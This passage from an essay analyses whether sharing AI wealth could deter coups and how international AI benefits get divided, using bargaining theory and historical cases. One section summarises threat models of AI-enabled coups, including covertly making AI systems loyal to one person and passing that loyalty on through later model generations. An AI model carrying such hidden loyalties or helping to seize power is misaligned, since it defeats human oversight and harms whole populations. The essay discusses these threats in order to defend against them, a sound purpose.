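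If Ansell and Samuels are right, shares in AI companies might protect democracy by giving more people property to defend and the means to defend it. A monthly payment that the government could cancel would protect democracy much less.

Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, examined every transition to or from democracy between 1980 and 2000 in two widely used datasets. They looked for cases where poorer groups had demanded redistribution and rulers had given way because repression was becoming worse for them than conceding. Even with generous criteria, they found this in only 55 to 58 percent of transitions to democracy. In the others, foreign governments applied pressure, members of the elite fell out, or rulers expected to keep their influence after elections.

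Fewer than a third of the collapses of democracy fit the theory that the rich overthrow it to avoid redistribution. More often, one part of the elite turned on another, as when military factions removed elected leaders. In several cases, the person who overthrew democracy had promised the poor more redistribution. Sharing wealth widely would not have satisfied an ambitious general, though it might have reduced a populist's appeal.

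Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo argue in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018) that outgoing elites often design the democracies that replace them. More than two-thirds of the countries that became democratic after the Second World War did so under constitutions that the previous regime had written. Chile's constitution let General Augusto Pinochet remain head of the army for eight years after he gave up the presidency in 1990, and let the military and other institutions appoint senators. Albertus and Menaldo find that new democracies redistribute more when they do not inherit such a constitution. Acemoglu and Robinson, with two coauthors, reported in 2015 that democracy raises tax revenue but has no consistent effect on inequality. The vote may therefore secure people a share of the wealth less reliably than Acemoglu and Robinson's original model assumed.

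### Who joins a power grab

A would-be ruler has to recruit people to carry out a coup. Suppose he offers an army officer spoils worth 50 if it succeeds. The officer thinks it has a 40 percent chance, and he would lose 20 if it failed. His expected gain is 20 and his expected loss is 12, so joining is worth 8 to him. If staying loyal guarantees him a share of national wealth that he would forfeit by joining, he does better to stay loyal when that share is worth 15, but not when it is worth only 5.

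Like a payment to a rival state, the share deters the officer only if he would lose it by joining the coup. If he would lose it only if the coup failed, joining would be worth 14 to him, so a share of 15 would barely deter him.

His decision also depends on what he thinks others will do. The share of 15 deters him only if he thinks the coup has less than a 50 percent chance of succeeding. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers deciding whether to resist a coup mostly want to be on the winning side, so plotters try to convince them that success is inevitable. A guaranteed share might therefore discourage people from starting a coup but do little to stop others from joining one that seemed to be winning.

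Sharing wealth can also make a coup more attractive, because a successful ruler could seize everyone's share and divide it among his supporters. If this raised the officer's spoils from 50 to 80, joining would be worth 20, and he would give up his share of 15 to join. But people who expected to lose their shares would have more reason to resist. If their resistance lowered the chance of success to 30 percent, joining would be worth only 10, and he would stay out again. How easily a ruler could seize the shares therefore matters as much as their size. It is probably easier to take over one government fund than millions of private accounts, some of them abroad.

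Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), explains why the number of supporters also matters. The selectorate is everyone with some part in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A leader who depends on a few hundred people can make each of them rich, but one who depends on millions cannot give each of them much money, so he does better to provide things everyone can use, such as roads or schools.

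A small coalition chosen from a large selectorate also tends to be loyal. If a leader needs 100 supporters and can pick them from 10,000 people, a supporter who defects to a rival has about a 1 percent chance of being among the 100 the rival picks, so he may stay with the current leader even for modest rewards.

A universal share is expensive protection against a small conspiracy. Giving 15 to each of a million people costs 15 million. A plotter who needs 100 of them can outbid that share by raising the spoils he promises each from 50 to 70, which adds only 2,000 to his costs. If he needs 100,000 people, the same increase costs him 2 million, and many more people can refuse or expose him. Sharing wealth therefore protects a country best when seizing power takes many willing helpers.

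### Coups without supporters

AI may greatly reduce the number of helpers a coup needs. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group seize power even in an established democracy. Robots could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and AI systems could do the work of officials who might otherwise resign. Strikes would lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs. If a ruler does not need these people, a guaranteed share of the wealth cannot prevent a coup by making them unwilling to help.

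Davidson and his coauthors describe three ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of state or military leader could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to himself and have each generation build the same loyalty into the next, until some of those systems controlled weapons. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack into the military's own robots. A plotter might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

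These scenarios require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and the first two also require governments or militaries to rely on it heavily. Until then, people have to build the systems, approve them and put them into service, and any of those people might refuse. But in the examples that Davidson and his coauthors give, people cooperate for reasons other than money. In one, managers at an AI company reject ethical limits because the limits would reduce productivity. In another, a military deploys robots without settling whether they should obey the law or the head of state, because it fears falling behind a rival. A guaranteed income would not change either decision, although an agreement that eased the rivalry might change the second.

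The same technology could also make supporters more reluctant to join. Forethought points out that a new ruler could later replace even his closest allies with AI. An officer who foresees this should doubt that he will receive his spoils. If he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the ruler will pay him after a successful coup, joining is worth nothing to him on average, and even the share of 5 would keep him out. With that share, he would join only if he were at least 85 percent sure of being paid. A modest share could therefore help prevent a coup while plotters still need human help and cannot credibly promise to reward it.

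William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, recommends promoting credible benefit sharing as one of several ways to reduce the risk of AI-enabled coups. He also recommends constraints on the use of AI to assist a coup, more than one supplier of military AI, and export controls to slow autocracies down. He worries that the winner of a coup might become a global dictator, which would be worse than the loss of one country's democracy. The dictator would probably be unusually ruthless, and under their rule people could no longer improve their moral views through open argument, and groups with different values could no longer gain by trading with each other.

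Sharing wealth can give people less reason to back a coup, but it does little to satisfy the person plotting one. It can therefore support measures that make a coup harder to carry out, but it cannot replace them. Davidson and his coauthors put more weight on rules that prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup, audits for secret loyalties, and access to the best systems for several independent groups. These measures share control and information, so they would still matter if a coup no longer needed human supporters.

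### When payments keep rulers in power

A ruler can also use payments to discourage people from resisting him. In early 2011, as protests spread across the Arab world, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, wages and benefits. The monarchy survived, though it also banned demonstrations and sent police to prevent them.

Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He suggests that governments with oil income can keep taxes low and spend generously, which weakens demands for accountability, and can also afford larger security forces. Kevin Tsui (2011) estimated that discovering 100 billion barrels of oil, roughly what Iraq began with, leaves a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below its earlier trend after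 30 years.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) disagreed after following countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800. They found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic than it would otherwise have been. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil income from foreign companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger comes from oil money that goes directly to rulers. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one.

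Hadshar made the comparison with AI in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. If AI did most of the valuable work, governments could get their revenue from AI companies and would no longer need to tax ordinary people's wages. Citizens would lose the leverage of being able to withhold their labor. She imagines that elections would continue, but voters would choose whichever candidate offered the best handouts while a small group decided foreign policy, investment and how AI is used. Many people might accept this because they were getting richer.

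In 2010, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argued that a leader facing a possible revolution can either provide more public goods or restrict the ones that help opponents organize, such as a free press and freedom of assembly. Restrictions make the economy less productive, which does less harm to a leader with income from oil or foreign aid than to one who depends on taxes. A government funded by AI profits might likewise lose little by restricting these freedoms.

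Payments can win support. Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito (2011) studied a cash program in Uruguay by comparing households just above and just below its eligibility cutoff. Recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one. Uruguay was a democracy, though, and supporting a government that reduces poverty is different from accepting a dictatorship.

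Benefits do not always make people compliant. Otto von Bismarck, Germany's chancellor, introduced health, accident and old-age insurance in the 1880s, partly to reconcile workers to a state in which parliament could not appoint ministers. The Social Democrats still increased their share of the vote from about 20 percent in 1890 to 35 percent in 1912.

South Korea and Taiwan are more troubling examples. Both redistributed land around 1950, when their governments feared communism, but neither became a democracy until decades later. Acemoglu and Robinson report that South Korea's reform covered half of its farmland, and they think the two countries' reforms may have kept inequality low enough to delay demands for political change. Even a lasting transfer of property can therefore prevent unrest without giving people political power.

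If people can lose their share of the wealth for joining a coup, the same threat can also stop them from protesting against one. The officer stayed loyal because he would forfeit 15 by joining a coup. Suppose a citizen values helping to block a power grab at 12. She will protest if her share is safe, but not if the ruler can take away her 15 for protesting. A law could let independent courts confiscate the shares of people who take part in a coup while protecting everyone else's, but this safeguard would fail if the ruler controlled the courts.

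### Public AI wealth funds

American politicians have begun to propose ways for the public to own part of the AI industry. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50 percent levy on AI companies, paid to the government in shares. He thinks the public deserves a share because AI is built on the work of so many people (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). The same month, President Trump said he would meet AI executives to discuss giving something back to the public, and promised that the public would "become very rich." In 2025 he had ordered officials to draft plans for a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund).

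Norway's oil fund is worth more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 for each citizen. An American AI fund would start much smaller per person. If it owned half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic, and each company were worth $1 trillion, it would hold about $2,900 per American. Paying out 4 percent a year would give each person less than $120. That would do little to make anyone feel secure, although the payments could become large if AI came to dominate the economy.

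A fund can spread income without spreading power, because shares usually carry votes and the fund's managers would cast them. If the president could appoint and dismiss those managers, a 50 percent stake might give him great influence over the companies whose systems a coup would use. The government's recent investments show that income and control can be separated. It acquired about a tenth of Intel in 2025 but agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. Its "golden share" in US Steel lets the president block certain decisions but pays no dividends.

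Ownership could also make the government a less reliable regulator. Zuckerman suggests that AI companies may welcome a public fund as protection against regulation and competition. A government that relied on their profits to pay popular dividends would find it harder to delay a dangerous model or break up a dominant company. Norway limits this problem by investing its fund in small stakes in thousands of companies abroad, but an American AI fund would hold large stakes in a few companies at home.

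Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment account since 1982. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022, and the state supreme court upheld his decision. Mike Dunleavy won the next election for governor after promising to restore full dividends and repay what residents had missed. The episode shows how easily an official can reduce a payment that people regard as theirs. It also resembles Hadshar's picture of elections about handouts, although Alaskans could punish the cut only because they still had real elections.

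Giving citizens the shares directly would spread shareholder votes as well as income, but citizens might not keep the shares. In 1992 Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and managers and a small group of businessmen ended up controlling the most valuable companies. A law could forbid Americans to sell their AI shares and let them choose who voted on their behalf. Even then, most citizens would know little about the decisions that mattered, and shareholders do not usually decide whom an AI system obeys.

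A fund's charter could deal with that question more directly. In return for public investment, companies could agree to outside audits for secret loyalties and report regularly to Congress on what their systems can do. The fund could also take part of its return in computing power and give courts, legislators and journalists access to the best models, which Hadshar recommends. An independent board with members from both parties could oversee these terms and cast the fund's votes, so that no president controlled them alone. These terms would be most useful if Congress adopted them before AI could replace the people who would have to enforce them.

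## Whether to pay those who can threaten or those in need

A national AI fund could pay every citizen the same amount. An international fund would have to divide its money among countries that differ greatly in how much they need it and how much harm they could do if left out.

Suppose the winner of an AI race sets aside 100 units of its gains for three other countries. A nuclear-armed rival with 100 million people would rather sabotage the winner's data centers than accept less than 55. A middle power with 20 million people makes a part that the winner's chip factories need, and it could get 35 by selling the part elsewhere. A poor country with 280 million people can neither hurt the winner nor withhold anything it needs.

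If the winner only wants to keep the peace, it will pay the rival 55 and the middle power 35. It may add 5 to each payment in case it has underestimated their demands. Fairness may instead require giving each person the same amount, if developers owe everyone compensation for the risks they impose. If the fortunate should make up for the bad luck of being born poor, most or all of the money should go to the poor country.

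| Aim of the fund | Rival | Middle power | Poor country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Pay each person equally | 25 | 5 | 70 |
| Help only the neediest | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Neither fair division would last. The rival would do better by sabotage than by accepting 25, and the middle power would sell its part elsewhere. If the poor country received more than 10, one of the others would have a reason to break the agreement.

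### Threat advantage

A threat advantage is the larger share that a party gets because it could do harm if refused. In 1955 the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used bargaining theory to divide playing time between a pianist named Luke and his neighbor Matthew, a trumpeter, who disturbed each other when they played at once. Luke preferred silence to both of them playing at once, but Matthew preferred both playing to silence. Matthew therefore had less to lose if they failed to agree, so Braithwaite gave him 26 evenings to Luke's 17.

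In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls objected that, by the same method, a drummer who did not care whether his neighbor played could claim every evening for himself. He denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" was a conception of justice. He asked instead what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society or whom they could threaten. Someone equally likely to be any of the 400 million people in the example would have a 70 percent chance of living in the poor country, and would be unlikely to agree to give it nothing. But Rawls did not rely on such odds, and he designed the test for a single society, not for relations between countries.

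The game theorist Binmore (2007) replies in *The Origins of Fair Play* that working fairness norms "are not substitutes for power". When people deal with each other repeatedly, many different arrangements can be stable, because each person can punish anyone who breaks them. Binmore argues that fairness evolved as a way to choose among them, much as a country has to choose which side of the road to drive on. A norm that required an unstable arrangement would fail, because someone would gain by ignoring it. In the example, fairness could settle only what happens to the last 10.

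Binmore defends a version of Rawls's egalitarian conclusion for people who care only about themselves, and does not think the strong should simply take what they can. His main evidence comes from hunter-gatherers, who shared food, especially meat, fairly equally and had no bosses. Any hunter might come home with nothing the next day, so sharing insured everyone against hunger. The group ridiculed, shunned or finally expelled those who refused to share. But a country that had already won the AI race would no longer need such insurance.

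Binmore also cites research suggesting that people consider a division fair when each person's gain over the status quo is proportional to that person's social standing. If the status quo is what each country could get without a deal, and all three have equal standing, they would split the last 10 equally, giving the rival 58.3, the middle power 38.3 and the poor country 3.3. This treats the countries equally in a sense, but leaves the original inequality of power almost untouched. Binmore warns that our sense of fairness did not evolve for problems on the scale of a nation state.

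David Gauthier took a position between these two in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His bargainers are self-interested, but none may profit by making others worse off than they would be if that bargainer did not exist. The middle power could still charge for its part, because refusing to sell would leave the winner no worse off than if the middle power did not exist, but the rival could not charge for refraining from sabotage. This matches a common intuition that a hard bargain differs from extortion. Gauthier's approach would do little for the poor country, however, because his bargainers divide only what they produce together, and a country with nothing to contribute would have no claim.

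### Whether paying for restraint invites threats

If the winner pays only countries that can harm it, other countries have a reason to become harmful. Suppose the poor country could spend 8 on a laboratory that ignored all safety rules, and the winner might then offer it 15 to close the laboratory. Building it would be worthwhile if the poor country thought the chance of payment was above 53 percent. The winner could announce that it will never pay for new threats, but it would be tempted to make an exception if the laboratory were really dangerous.

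The best-known test of this worry is the Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in October 1994. The year before, North Korea had announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after international inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. In spring 1994 it unloaded fuel containing enough plutonium for about five bombs from its Yongbyon reactor, and American officials considered an air strike.

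Under the agreement, North Korea would stay in the treaty, shut down the reactor and its plutonium plant, stop building two larger reactors, and let inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, an international consortium would build it two modern reactors that were less suitable for making bombs, by a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. The United States also promised to move toward normal relations and to formally assure North Korea that it would not use nuclear weapons against it. North Korea would dismantle its old facilities only when the new reactors were complete.

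The freeze at Yongbyon lasted eight years, and inspectors confirmed it. The United States was slower to carry out its side of the agreement. Republicans who disliked the agreement won control of Congress weeks after its signing, fuel often arrived late, and Washington did not ease major economic sanctions until 2000. The consortium did not pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea had secretly sought equipment for enriching uranium, another route to a bomb, with help from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network. The Agreed Framework dealt mainly with plutonium, but it also committed North Korea to work toward implementing an earlier agreement with South Korea that prohibited enrichment.

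In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea about enriching uranium. They said its diplomats had admitted to it, but North Korea later denied this. The consortium stopped delivering oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant, but this did not settle how far the program had got by 2002.

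Critics of the agreement see it as a reward for blackmail, and North Korea's later behavior partly supports this view. When the United States became suspicious of an underground site in 1998, North Korea asked for $300 million to let Americans inspect it. Americans inspected the site the next year, as Washington increased its food aid, and found empty tunnels. In 2007, four months after its first nuclear test, North Korea agreed to shut down the Yongbyon reactor again in return for up to a million tons of fuel oil or equivalent aid.

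Defenders reply that the freeze worked while it lasted. The two larger reactors could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, and North Korea never finished them. The political scientist Leon Sigal argued that North Korea was playing tit for tat, cooperating when the United States kept its promises and retaliating when it did not. On this view, the United States greatly reduced the danger for roughly $400 million, while South Korea and Japan paid for most of the reactor project.

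The two readings differ over what North Korea wanted. If it was willing to trade the bomb for security and better relations, faster American compliance might have saved the deal. If it wanted both the bomb and the aid, the payments could only delay the bomb. The evidence fits a mixture of the two. North Korea had its own reasons to want a bomb, so the payments probably did not create the program, but its leaders may well have learned from them that a crisis could bring in money.

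The agreement also let North Korea sell the same restraint twice, because it kept the reactor and the used fuel. A government paid to pause its AI training could do something similar if it kept all its chips. The other side could prevent this by buying the chips or moving them abroad, but the government that paused could then no longer restart, as North Korea could, if the other side broke its promise.

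### Aid follows leverage

Governments already give more to countries that can do something for them. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, studied American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001. Ten of the 15 members of the UN Security Council serve two-year terms and then have to leave, so the researchers could compare the same country with and without a vote. Joining the Council raised a country's American aid by 59 percent on average, or about $16 million a year in 1996 dollars for a country receiving the average amount of aid.

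The 59 percent figure is fairly uncertain, but the pattern behind it is hard to explain by a country's need, or by the attention that membership brings to that need. Kuziemko and Werker sorted years by how often *The New York Times* mentioned the Security Council. Members received nearly 170 percent more aid than usual in the third of years with the most mentions, and essentially nothing extra in the third with the fewest. Aid rose in the year a country was elected to the Council and fell back almost as soon as it left, although a country does not suddenly become less poor when its term ends. Yemen lost American aid after it voted against authorizing force against Iraq.

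Temporary members of the UN Security Council have no veto, and by one measure each has less than 0.2 percent of the Council's voting power. If so little leverage affects aid this much, the ability to damage a rival's data centers would probably affect aid far more.

Other research suggests that the extra money may do little for the people in these countries. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found that the International Monetary Fund attached about 30 percent fewer conditions to its loans when the borrower was on the Council. In 2010 Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith reported that after countries were elected to the Council, they grew more slowly and became less democratic than similar countries. A donor that pays for a government's vote gets what it wanted once the vote is cast, however the government spends the money.

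### Where AI sharing goes now

The main American program for spreading AI abroad helps companies sell it. In April the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to offer foreign buyers everything from chips to finished applications (International Trade Administration, *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reported that the department chose the first 33 groups in November. By then it had renamed the program "SI Exports", for "super intelligence". American diplomats will promote the packages, and the companies will get faster export reviews and referrals for federal financing, but the financing is not guaranteed.

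American content should normally make up at least 51 percent of the hardware's value, and no company from China or another "country of concern" may join a group. The International Trade Administration's four considerations for choosing packages are compliance with the program's rules, American policy goals, national security and cybersecurity. None concerns how much the recipients need AI. A proposal has a stronger case if American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. A poor country may therefore get more attention from the American government if China is also trying to win it over, much as Council members got more aid when their votes mattered.

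Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the program should be even more strategic, serving as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway.

The United States has also taken an interest in countries that control important supplies. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported in July that the United States had signed more than 28 agreements on critical minerals, partly to reduce its reliance on China. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reported that the State Department launched a program the next month to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies. By comparison, Dennis and colleagues mention a 2024 American pledge of $100 million for AI training and access in developing countries, about 14 cents for each person in extreme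 poverty.

China directs more of its official effort at poorer countries. *中国为世界拿出了一张AI机遇清单* (王, 2026), a state news agency report, lists the promises China made in July. China will offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, build AI centers for six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and extend its weather-warning system to 30 countries. Spread evenly over 100 countries, the training places would come to ten a year for each. The promises would do little to raise low-income countries' share of the world's data center capacity, which is less than 0.1 percent according to World Bank figures cited in the report.

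China also has something to gain. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. The founders include Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, according to *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), an opinion article in a Chinese state outlet. These governments may support China in negotiations over AI rules and buy Chinese systems. Wiaterek and Snoeij compare AI sharing to foreign aid, which countries also use to compete for influence. Delegates at a conference in Shanghai warned that a split between rival systems could isolate emerging markets and concentrate advanced computing in rich countries (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access to avoid digital divide*).

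The United Nations comes closest to distributing by need, but it has the least money to distribute. In 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a fund of $1 billion to $3 billion, raised through voluntary contributions, to help developing countries use AI. Even $3 billion, divided among everyone in extreme poverty, would come to a single payment of about $4 each.

| Source | Main recipients | What they would get | Main conditions |
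|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Allies and other approved buyers | AI systems at a price, with diplomatic support | Mostly American hardware, no Chinese partners |
| China | Developing countries and regional groups | 5,000 training places, AI centers, weather warnings | None announced with the July promises |
| United Nations | Developing countries | A proposed $1–3 billion fund | Donors must choose to contribute |

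### Whether one fund could serve both aims

Helping the needy might not require taking much from the powerful if AI makes the world far richer. Suppose the winner's fund grows from 100 to 1,000. If the rival and the middle power still want 55 and 35, up to 910 is left for the poor country. Their demands might grow with the fund, since a richer winner has more to lose. But even if they rose tenfold, the poor country could receive 100, as much as the original fund.

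But a low cost does not give the winner a reason to pay. In 1970 the UN General Assembly asked rich countries to spend 0.7 percent of their national income on aid. In 2024 they spent about 0.33 percent, a smaller share than in the early 1960s, although they had grown much richer. Great wealth would make it easier to meet everyone's basic needs, but the record of foreign aid gives little reason to expect this to happen automatically.

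A self-interested winner might also help weak countries because they could become important later. If the poor country has a 5 percent chance of someday being able to demand 60, its goodwill might be worth up to 3 now. That is a small sum, and the goodwill may not last. A winner who reasons this way would also favor countries with large markets or valuable minerals over those with the poorest people, and some countries may lose what leverage they have if AI replaces their workers or finds substitutes for their exports. A stronger country might also bargain for weaker ones. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could demand better terms for poorer countries as well as for itself, because it is OpenAI's second-largest market and the largest one open to the big technology companies.

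Under a universal rule, such as an equal payment for every person, no country can raise its share by making threats. A poor country would gain nothing by building a dangerous laboratory. It would also know in advance what it would receive, and would not have to support the foreign policy of the winner of the AI race to get it.

Governments could still manipulate such a rule in other ways. Nigeria divides federal revenue among its states partly by population, and the states have repeatedly accused each other of inflating the census. Powerful donors can also influence an institution that is supposed to serve everyone. Kuziemko and Werker found that Security Council members received more UN aid in important years, and that the effect seemed to come mainly from UNICEF, the children's agency, over which the United States has long had great influence. The deeper problem, which Binmore raised, is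 that the winner would soon have to make an exception for the rival, because the rival could get more by sabotage.

The winner could make a fairer division possible by reducing what the others can gain from threats. Better-protected data centers and verified limits on both sides' AI projects might lower the rival's demand from 55 to 25, and a second supplier might lower the middle power's from 35 to 5. Paying each person equally would then give the rival and the middle power enough to keep the agreement, and the poor country could receive its 70. But once the winner had little to fear from anyone, it could also keep the 70 for itself.
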